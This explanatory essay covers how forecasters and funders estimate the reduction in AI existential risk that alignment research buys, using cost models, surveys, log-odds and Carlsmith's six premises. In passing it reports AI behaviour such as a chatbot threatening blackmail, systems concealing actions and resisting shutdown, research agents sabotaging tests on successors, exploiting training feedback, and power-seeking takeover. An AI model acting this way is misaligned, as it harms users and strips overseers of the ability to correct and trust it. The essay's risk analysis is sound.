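# Estimating how much alignment research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe

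## What these estimates calculate, and in which units

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers, forecasters and funders try to estimate how much a given amount of this work lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The estimates tend to be small, perhaps a hundredth of a percentage point for some sum of money, and people use them to choose between grants, careers and causes. There is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Each estimate is built from judgments, so a reader needs to know what those judgments were and what the unit means.

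The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Mild cases have already occurred, such as when an early version of one leading chatbot produced threats to blackmail and expose a user. The worry behind the estimates is a far more capable system that conceals its actions and resists shutdown. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes a definition of alignment as "getting the AI to 'try to do the right thing' by human standards". In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats alignment as one part of safety research, alongside interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. Many estimates cover all safety research, and a figure for the average safety researcher may not hold for someone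 working on alignment.

Published estimates define "existential catastrophe" in different ways. Under the usual definition, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early or permanently loses most of its chance of a desirable future. Besides extinction, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is irremediably flawed, and the later ruin of a good one. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would most naturally count as a flawed civilisation, though whether it counts at all depends on how good the resulting future is. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". Linch's *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a forum post about what funders should pay for a small cut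 in risk, counts any catastrophe that permanently holds the value of the future below half of what it could have been. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Others model only extinction, which is a narrower event.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. Bostrom describes it as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence available now. In this sense, he says, an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Research that showed alignment to be easier than people feared would lower everyone's credence in catastrophe, but it would not make the world safer unless somebody acted differently as a result. An estimate of what research achieves should therefore count only the changes it causes in the world.

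### The chain from money to risk

Nearly every model assumes the same sequence. Money buys researcher-years (one person's full-time research for a year), the researcher-years yield a method, the method works on powerful systems, the developers who matter use it in time, and the risk falls. As a formula:

n = B ÷ c

ΔR = R × M(n) × W × A × F

- B is the budget and c the full cost of a researcher-year, so n is the number of researcher-years.
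- R is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody does the research in question.
- M(n) is the probability that n researcher-years produce a useful method that nobody else would have produced in time.
- W is the probability that the method works on powerful systems, given that it exists.
- A is the adoption probability, the chance that the developers who matter use the method before it is too late, given that it works.
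- F is the share of the baseline risk that the method removes, given all of the above.
- ΔR is the resulting fall in risk, in absolute terms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people working for three years have a 2% chance of producing a method that would not otherwise have existed. The method has a 30% chance of working on powerful systems and a 50% chance of adoption. If it works and is adopted, it removes a tenth of a 25% baseline risk. The reduction in risk is then ΔR = 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.000075, or 0.0075 percentage points. This is tiny even though none of the inputs is extreme, and doubling any one of them would only double it.

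The formula's first factor, R, should be the baseline risk in worlds where the method exists, works and gets used, and these worlds may be safer than average. If the companies willing to adopt a new method are careful ones, and the baseline risk with them in the lead is 10%, the same research lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points instead of 0.0075. Multiplying a general baseline by a general adoption probability assumes that the two are independent.

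A research result can most easily fail at W and A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems grow more capable, and cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback that trains them. The deadline for a method to be ready may come before any dangerous product goes on sale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes companies putting AI agents in charge of AI research itself. If those agents are misaligned, they could sabotage the tests on their successors, and each misaligned generation would be more capable than the last. If a method arrived after such a handoff, there might be nobody in a position to apply it.

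F can also be negative. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, includes a calculator for the value of a research career. One commenter called the possibility of net harm the biggest thing missing from the model, arguing that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. The calculator's author suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which only lowers the expected cut from 10% to 8%. This didn't persuade the commenter, who wanted anyone entering the field to have a theory of how earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. The objection seems right, because adding a small chance of equally large harm barely changes the total, while a real mechanism of harm would apply to some kinds of research and not to others.

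Some models fold the whole chain into a single curve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, writes the extinction risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, N is the number of people paying, and α is the effectiveness of what they spend. In Jones's baseline, the one-time risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. With these values, the first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%, half as large a reduction. The average and marginal effects therefore differ, and a donor deciding what to do with the next million needs the marginal one.

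Jones had no data to fit α to and therefore chose a plausible value and varied it widely. Gan says that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Splitting the curve back into steps still requires guesses, though it shows where they are. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says one could estimate the chance of success at each step, and perhaps learn from it, but warns that this means leaving scientific practice for subjective estimation. Others may reject the numbers, and someone who takes the exercise far enough may stop trusting their own.

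The researcher-year is a slightly dated unit. In Gan's model, the input to safety research is a share of a laboratory's computing power, and an hour of human work may achieve more as AI systems take over parts of the research. An estimate based on researcher-years from 2022 needs some adjustment before it applies to 2026.

### Where the baseline comes from

Most estimators take R from a survey or from their own judgment. For the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, for example, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an event for invited leaders in the field, asked attendees in February 2026 for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, the middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine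 people gave 70% or more.

The question behind the 25% covers every cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so the figure is an upper bound on the risk that alignment research could remove. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

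Commenters objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of views, and guessed that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A second was more concerned that the results averaged the answers of real thought leaders with those of everyone else who attended. A third pointed out that people who expect little danger, or think powerful AI is far off, seldom become AI safety leaders. An organiser accepted that the event selects for concern about existential risk, but doubted that its reading list had swayed many answers. The third objection matters most for the baseline because this selection biases the figure upwards. The reading list is more relevant to what attendees wanted to fund. Forecasters chosen for their accuracy on other questions give far lower figures. In one tournament,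 they put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% from the domain experts.

### Absolute and relative reductions

An absolute reduction is the fall in risk in percentage points. The usual unit is the basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. For smaller effects, some writers use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One basis point is 100 microdooms. The imaginary team above lowered the risk by 0.75 basis points, or 75 microdooms, which is 2.5 microdooms per researcher-year. For scale, Linch uses Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk this century. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million, so eliminating it would lower existential risk by one microdoom, or 0.01 basis points. He puts the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, so eliminating that would lower existential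 risk by 10 basis points.

A relative reduction is the fall in probability as a share of the baseline. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that "a 20% reduction" can mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or an absolute fall from 30% to 10%. A 1% relative reduction equals 25 basis points at a baseline of 25% but only 0.25 basis points at a baseline of 0.25%, so two people who agree on the research's relative effect can still differ a hundredfold about its value.

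The career calculator shows how much the absolute reduction in risk depends on the baseline. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms, and it started from a baseline of 0.75%, which the author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%. Using that figure, with every other input unchanged, makes the absolute reduction 33 times as large. The author has since endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

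The relative effect of research can vary with the baseline risk, although many models assume it is constant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, simulates a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. The policy lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The absolute reduction is larger at the higher baseline (2,400 basis points against 1,100), but the relative reduction is smaller (32% against 44%).

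The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's policy cuts H by nearly the same proportion in both cases, about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, because safety knowledge in the model scales the hazard down. Halving the hazard also nearly halves the probability when the risk is low, but it lowers a 99% risk only to 90%. The inputs are other people's judgments and Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, but the arithmetic holds for any model of this type. Anyone who applies a relative reduction to a new baseline is making an assumption about how the research works.

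Absolute reductions have the advantage that they can be multiplied directly by what is at stake, as in Bostrom's best-known calculation. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, then lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a hundredth of a microdoom) is worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad objects that the calculation needs a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years in which those lives would take place, while people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. With a constant risk r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If a project lowers this century's risk by one basis point and every later century carries a 20% risk, the project adds only about 0.13 basis points to the chance of surviving ten centuries. The benefit does not shrink this way if risk soon drops to a permanently low level, which many advocates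 of this work expect and Thorstad treats as a separate hypothesis.

Even when an estimate covers only this century, a reduction of one basis point can mean two different things, and a cost per basis point means little until its author says which. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, which collects answers to Linch's question, notes that most people seemed to mean one basis point off the century's total risk, though this was unclear. One respondent gave separate ranges for that and for one basis point off the risk in every year of the century, which is nearly a hundred times as large a reduction when risk is low.

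### Log-odds

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a third scale, the log-odds of survival. If s is the probability of survival, the odds are s ÷ (1 − s), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky thought survival so unlikely that doubling its probability would still leave it close to zero, so nothing anyone did would seem to matter when measured in probabilities. He pictured the chance of success as a logistic curve, flat where the situation is hopeless, steep in the middle, and flat again where it is safe. On a log-odds scale, that curve becomes a straight line, so a contribution of a given size counts the same at any point along it.

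Measuring contributions in log-odds gives identical projects the same credit, whatever order they come in. If the chance of survival starts at 1% and ten projects each add 0.5 to the log-odds, together they raise the chance to 60%. Measured in probability, the first project adds 64 basis points and the tenth adds about 1,240, although they differ only in their order.

A drawback of measuring in log-odds is that the same gain can change the probability of survival by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. A gain of 0.1 adds about 250 basis points to a 50% chance of survival and about 10 to a 1% chance.

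| Baseline risk | 1% relative cut in risk, in basis points | Gain of 0.1 in log-odds of survival, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 |
| 25% | 25 | 183 |
| 1% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.25% | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Relative reductions are also most misleading in the top row, where cutting a 99% risk by 1% nearly doubles the chance of survival but sounds negligible.

Yudkowsky's case was partly about motivation. He called the new goal "dignity". *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that this replaces survival, a goal that is either met or not, with one that a person can always advance a little. The same post cautions that changing one's goals is risky. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but objects to the mindset, which its author finds demotivating and depressing.

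Log-odds and probability can rank grants differently when the baseline chance of survival is uncertain. With a single agreed baseline the rankings match, because one measure always rises with the other. Suppose instead that the chance of survival seems equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Project A adds 0.3 to the log-odds if the chance is 1% and nothing if it is 50%, while project B adds 0.1 only if it is 50%. On average, A adds 0.15 to the log-odds and B adds 0.05, so A looks three times as good by that measure. But A raises the overall chance of survival by 17 basis points, and B raises it by 125.

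## Estimating one researcher's effect from the whole field's effect

The chain from money to risk needs a probability for every link, and few people have much feel for the chance that one person's project will matter. The simplest alternative is to guess how much risk the whole field removes, then assign a share of it to one more person. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* defends this top-down approach because the total is large enough for people to have intuitions about it, whereas one researcher's effect is a product of several small probabilities. The guess about the total matters most, but the method of dividing it can also change the answer severalfold.

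### Average and marginal effects

A set of deliberately simple models from 2023 illustrates the method. One uses three inputs: the current number of people working on AI safety (350), an ideal number (100,000), and the absolute reduction in risk that a field of the ideal size would achieve (20 percentage points). It assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, as might happen if people do the most valuable work first. The published estimate is that one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

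A curve that fits this description is

E(N) = 0.20 × ln(N) ÷ ln(100,000)

where N is the number of people in the field and E(N) is the risk they remove. The effect of one more person is E(351) − E(350), which comes to 0.0000496, or 49.6 microdooms. This matches the published figure to within one microdoom.

On the same curve, the first 350 people remove 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. The next person adds about a sixth of that average. With logarithmic returns, the average effect in a field of N people is ln(N) times the marginal effect, so dividing the field's total effect by its headcount overstates what a newcomer adds, by a factor of 5.9 for a field of 350 people and 7 for a field of 1,100.

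The field has grown since 2023. A 2025 count of safety organisations found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety (620 in the underlying data) and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. It probably missed many people. One academic objected that it counted only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and left out university researchers and Chinese groups who do the same work. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* allows for as many as 10,000 people, because some research is useful for safety without being called safety research.

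| People in the field | Risk removed so far, in percentage points | Average effect per person, in microdooms | Effect of one more person, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 model) | 10.2 | 291 | 50 |
| 620 (2025, technical only) | 11.2 | 180 | 28 |
| 1,100 (2025, everyone) | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
| 10,000 (broad definition) | 16.0 | 16 | 1.7 |

Using the 2025 count cuts the estimated value of a new career by about two-thirds, to 16 microdooms. That value may fall further, since safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026. If 2,000 of them stayed in the field, in addition to the 1,100 already counted, the next person's career would be worth 5.6 microdooms.

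The ideal size matters much less than the current size. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the original estimate from 50 microdooms to 35. The estimate is directly proportional to the 20-point total reduction, which is possible only if the baseline risk is at least 20%, as the 2023 models explicitly assume. At a baseline of 25%, the curve gives a reduction of 1.2 points per doubling, or about 4.8% of the risk. That is close to the 5% per doubling in the career calculator described earlier, although the calculator is based on cumulative effort and the curve on the number of people. The curve doesn't include time, so a career that ends after three years because powerful AI has arrived gets the same 16 microdooms as one that lasts thirty.

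Returns might not diminish everywhere. A brilliant researcher may achieve little alone but a great deal with an organisation around them, in which case the people who complete the team add more than the average. This could well be true of particular teams, but the marginal effect would exceed the average across the whole field only if most newcomers completed a team in this way. Another of the 2023 models assumes constant returns, with growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, so each newcomer would avert about 10 microdooms.

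### Unequal researchers

The curve treats everyone as equally productive. Another model from the same set assumes that impact follows a Pareto distribution, with 10% of people producing 90% of the effect. If 350 people together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, the top 35 would account for 9 of those points, or about 2,570 microdooms each. The other 315 would account for the remaining point, or about 32 microdooms each.

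In the published results, a person at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, the median person 31, and a person at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, so at least nine in ten people fall below it. Someone who knew nothing about their own prospects could use the mean as their expected value, but people usually have some evidence. A strong publication record or a place in a top doctoral programme suggests a larger effect, and years of middling results suggest a smaller one.

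These figures are shares of the field's total, so they are averages in the sense above. Combining the skew with logarithmic returns gives a lower estimate. The median person does about a ninth as much as the mean person, and so contributes about 5 microdooms in a field of 350 people (31 ÷ 286 × 50), or just under 2 in a field of 1,100.

### A benchmark in dollars

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses the top-down method to price technical safety research. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned the work as a guide to which projects deserve funding, and the benchmark is meant as a standard for other projects to beat. It has four inputs, each a range:

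- The AI safety community has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
- The community has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- The average member has worked in the field for 3 to 7 years so far.

Multiplying the number of people, the annual cost per person and the number of years gives the money spent, and dividing that by the reduction in risk gives the cost per basis point. For example, if 1,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year each, the field has cost $500 million. If it has lowered the risk by half a percentage point, the cost is $10 million per basis point. The published range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Setting all four inputs to their most favourable values would give about $0.3 million, and setting them to their least favourable would give $10.5 billion, but they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

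The choice of average matters a great deal with a range this wide. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in some draws the field has removed almost no risk and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. The same model gives a mean risk reduction of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use this last figure.

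At the benchmark's median, a researcher-year averts roughly 0.4 microdooms, so five years of work avert about 2. At its expensive end, $1.25 billion per basis point, five years avert about 0.04. The logarithmic curve gives an average of 111 microdooms per person for a field of 1,100. Most of the gap comes from the assumed total reduction, which is 12 points on the curve and at most 2 points in the benchmark. Neither total is well supported. The reason given in the benchmark's footnote for the upper bound of 2 points is that the reduction is "definitely lower than 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%" and that 2% seemed reasonable. The 2023 models also led their author to conclude that an additional safety professional averts at least one microdoom.

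SoGive added a note doubting all four inputs. It suspected that the community had removed more risk than the range allowed, that the community might be smaller, that each person might cost more, and that the average career so far might be much shorter. The higher cost per person would make safety research look more expensive, while the other three changes would make it look cheaper.

The benchmark is an average over past work, so it may not hold for the future work a donor would fund. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* addresses this with the example of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The paper expects MATS to do at least as well per dollar as the community's average because it selects and trains unusually talented people. However, with logarithmic returns and a field of 1,100, an additional fellow would have to be about seven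 times as productive as the average researcher to match the average effect. Under the Pareto model, the only researchers this productive are in the top tenth, so the claim depends on how well MATS can identify them in advance.

The inputs also leave out any harm the community has done. The same work notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted imitators. It suggests funding only research with little potential for harm, accepting some chance that a grant does damage, or treating the extra attention to AI as already done. The last option seems reasonable for someone who joins in 2026, when AI already gets plenty of attention, but it doesn't address the harm from safety research that makes AI products easier to sell.

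### How large the total could be

Two surveys of people in the field give some idea of the whole field's effect. In May 2021, a short questionnaire went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability that too little technical research on AI safety would leave the future drastically less valuable than it might have been. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.

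For comparison, respondents were asked to imagine a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years of their own time (2 million researcher-years) before the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. Their answer serves as a ceiling on how much risk a realistic expansion of the field could remove. If the huge effort would remove 20 percentage points of risk, the average is 0.1 microdooms per researcher-year, though with diminishing returns the first few thousand researcher-years would remove far more risk than the last few thousand.

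The ceiling applies to research beyond what people will do anyway, and doesn't limit what the existing field has already achieved. On the logarithmic curve, a field of 350 has already removed about half of the 20 available points, but the median respondent thought 20 points could still be removed.

Respondents did not all answer the same question. Some counted cases where developers failed to apply an existing solution, which more research might not fix. One pointed out that a world with so much technical research would probably also put far more effort into governance, so the comparison would credit research with the effects of both. Answers ran from 1.9% to 98%, and a respondent near the low end would have to reject the 2023 curve outright.

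The questionnaire also asked about the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, higher than for the risk from a lack of research. Several people explained the difference by saying that whoever builds powerful AI might implement a solution badly or not at all, and one added that alignment might be impossible or always reduce performance too much.

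The other survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), asked more directly about the effect of the field. It was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 responded. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. Supposing that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no further work on AI safety and governance, the mean rose to 32% and the median to 25%. By these estimates, the community's future work would lower the probability by 9 percentage points using the means, or 15 using the medians.

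Both figures are far above the 2-point limit in the dollar benchmark, partly because they concern future work and include governance. Alignment research would account for only some of the reduction. Assuming an AI catastrophe had occurred, the median respondent to Clarke and colleagues' survey gave a 50% probability to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, with the rest going to war, misuse and other causes. The respondents were judging the importance of their own profession, which is a reason to expect some exaggeration, although they also know the work best.

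If the field's 1,100 people lower the probability of catastrophe by a total of 15 percentage points, the average is 136 microdooms per person. If the total is 0.01 points, the average is 0.09 microdooms. Dividing the credit more carefully can't make up for this 1,500-fold disagreement about the field's total effect.

### Credit and replaceability

A marginal effect is the effect of adding one more person, and marginal effects don't add up to the field's total. On the logarithmic curve, 350 people with a marginal effect of 50 microdooms each would account for 1.7 percentage points, but together they removed 10.2. The sum can also exceed the total. Suppose two researchers are both needed for a result that averts 10 microdooms. Losing either one would lose all 10, so each can truthfully claim 10, and a funder who added up the claims would count 20.

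Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this. A person's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when they join the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The two researchers get 5 microdooms each, because each arrives second in half of the orders. They would also get 5 each if either could have produced the result alone, even though removing one of them would then make no difference.

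Calculating Shapley values for the safety field would require knowing the level of existential risk with every possible subset of its members. For 350 people there are about 10¹⁰⁵ subsets, and nobody can observe the risk for even one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* calls Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomised trials, which would need several copies of the world. As a rough substitute, it suggests scaling an estimate down in proportion to the number of people or steps that the result depends on.

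If everyone in the field were identical, we could divide the total effect equally among them. On the 2023 curve, each share would be 291 microdooms, the average effect. Equal shares are a fair way to divide credit for past work, but someone deciding whether to join should still look at the marginal effect of 50 microdooms. The sum of the shares matters when a group decides together, such as when a large funder considers whether to support the whole field or none of it.

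Even the marginal effect assumes that a newcomer makes the field one person larger. Someone who takes a job that another applicant would have filled adds only the difference between what the two would achieve in it, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. If the other applicant would have been 90% as productive and leaves the field, the 16 microdooms for a new career in a field of 1,100 shrink to 1.6. Similarly, if somebody else would have found a result a year later, the benefit is only that of having it a year earlier.

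It isn't obvious how replaceable researchers are. Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests that many others could take each place. But many of these programmes tend to admit fewer people than they have room for, so an applicant who meets their standard may not displace anyone. A donor who pays for a new position avoids part of the problem, provided that the person hired would not otherwise have been doing safety research.

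### Stopping at research years

Evaluators of programmes that train or recruit researchers can avoid estimating the field's total effect by measuring the research itself. One unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which weights each year of work by the type of researcher, their ability, and the relevance of their topic. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. A year of work that an evaluator would trade for two such years counts as two QARYs. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with the programme minus the expected number without it, so the calculation already accounts for replaceability.

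In one set of estimates, a university student group that cost $350,000 produced 50 QARYs, or about 140 per million dollars. A workshop at a machine learning conference produced 3,300 per million dollars, and a $5,200 social event at the same conference produced 29,000. The last figure implies that one social event led to about 150 years of good research, which is hard to believe, and the estimates came with many caveats. But a sceptic can at least check parts of them by finding out how many people attended and what they worked on afterwards.

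Converting QARYs into basis points would bring back the disagreement about the total. If a QARY averts 0.4 microdooms, as an average researcher-year does at the median of the dollar benchmark, the student group spent about $1.8 million per basis point of risk reduction. If a QARY averts 3.2 microdooms, which is 16 spread over five years, the group spent about $0.2 million per basis point. The student group looks worse than the workshop either way, so an evaluator choosing between the two doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

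The weights still depend heavily on judgment. A hypothetical prize for research on models that avoid seeking power scored 490 QARYs, while a similar real competition on detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models scored 26, mainly because its topic was judged less relevant. The estimates also discount research by 20% for each year of delay, on the theory that early work shapes a young field, so one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research gains 20% a year because better models will be available to study, one year today is worth only 0.23 of a year then, which reverses much of the case for funding established researchers over students. The estimates count only research, so a programme that persuaded a government to require safety testing would score zero.

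## Splitting the catastrophe into steps and finding which ones research changes

An estimator can also work bottom-up by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities together. The estimator then asks which steps a piece of research would make less likely. This method doesn't require a guess about the whole field's effect, but it does require a separate guess for every step.

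*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a severe nuclear reactor accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. The paper points out that this works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) was an early attempt to apply the approach to AI that improves itself, meant partly to show which interventions could help.

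### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave six premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true:

- Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
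- Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build such systems.
- Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
- High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
- Disempowerment (40%): the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
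- Catastrophe (95%): this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0514, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, and warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but didn't give new values for the premises.

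### The effect of changing one step

If research makes aligned systems easier to build and lowers the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 30%, the product falls from 5.14% to 3.85%, a reduction of 128 basis points. The other five probabilities multiply to 0.128, so each percentage point cut from the probability of alignment difficulty lowers the product by 12.8 basis points.

Ten percentage points would be a very large effect for one project, and Carlsmith did not estimate what any intervention would do. The imaginary team in the first section had a 0.3% chance of producing a method that works and gets used (2% × 30% × 50%). If that method lowered the probability for alignment difficulty by ten points, the team's work would reduce the probability of catastrophe by an expected 0.39 basis points, or 39 microdooms.

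Carlsmith's 40% also already includes the effect of research he expected, since he set it partly on the grounds that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Someone evaluating that research should compare the 40% with the higher figure that would apply without it.

His later revision could double the value of the research or leave it unchanged, depending on which premises became likelier. If alignment difficulty stayed at 40% and the other premises rose enough to bring the total to 10%, cutting alignment difficulty by ten points would lower the total by 250 basis points. If only alignment difficulty rose, it would have to reach 78% to produce the same total, and a ten-point cut would still lower the total by 128 basis points. Someone who now considers timelines and incentives certain would get a total of 9.9% from the remaining four premises, and the same cut would lower it by 247 basis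 points.

These calculations all hold the later steps fixed, but research could easily change those too. The table applies invented effects to Carlsmith's original numbers.

| What the research changes | Risk afterwards | Reduction, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 30% | 3.85% | 128 |
| The same, and high-impact failures fall from 65% to 55% and disempowerment from 40% to 35% | 2.85% | 228 |
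| The same fall in alignment difficulty, but high-impact failures rise from 65% to 75% | 4.45% | 69 |
| Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 30%, but only in the mildest cases | 4.62% | 52 |

The second row might describe a technique for reading a model's reasoning, which could help developers train a safe system and catch a dangerous one after release. In the third row, developers trust a method that only partly works and deploy their systems more widely, so failures are more likely wherever alignment is still hard. If the probability of high-impact failures rose to 87%, the benefit would disappear.

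The last row seems the most realistic to me of the possible complications, because research will probably solve the mildest cases first.

Suppose that ten of the 40 points are cases where alignment is only moderately hard, with a 10% chance that the later steps follow. Research that fixes only these cases removes little risk, and the remaining cases are more likely to end in catastrophe than the original average. Anyone who holds the later probabilities fixed is assuming that the cases research solves are as dangerous as the average case.

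### Other people's numbers

Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, rated the same premises for the company Good Judgment. Carlsmith published their May 2023 figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares of MIRI had already given quick numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
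|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 69% |
| Value of cutting alignment difficulty by ten points, in basis points | 128 | 3.6 | 767 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, but by their estimates the same research lowers the probability of catastrophe about 36 times less. Their estimates imply a 0.5% chance that the remaining steps follow if alignment turns out to be hard, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The value of alignment research therefore depends heavily on what people expect to happen after alignment fails, and alignment researchers have no special expertise in that subject.

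The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. Part of the gap may come from using medians, since the middle forecaster on one premise may not be in the middle on another. At 1%, the ten-point cut would lower the overall probability by about 17 basis points. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. That question allows another 130 years and doesn't require each of the six premises.

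The forecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise is partly a moral judgment about whether a future without human control would be bad. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.21% to 0.50%. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on this premise than on the others. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't move far towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is less proven. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, estimated the premises' probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3% overall, though he said in the Alignment Newsletter that 4% was probably more accurate.

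### Objections to multiplying the steps

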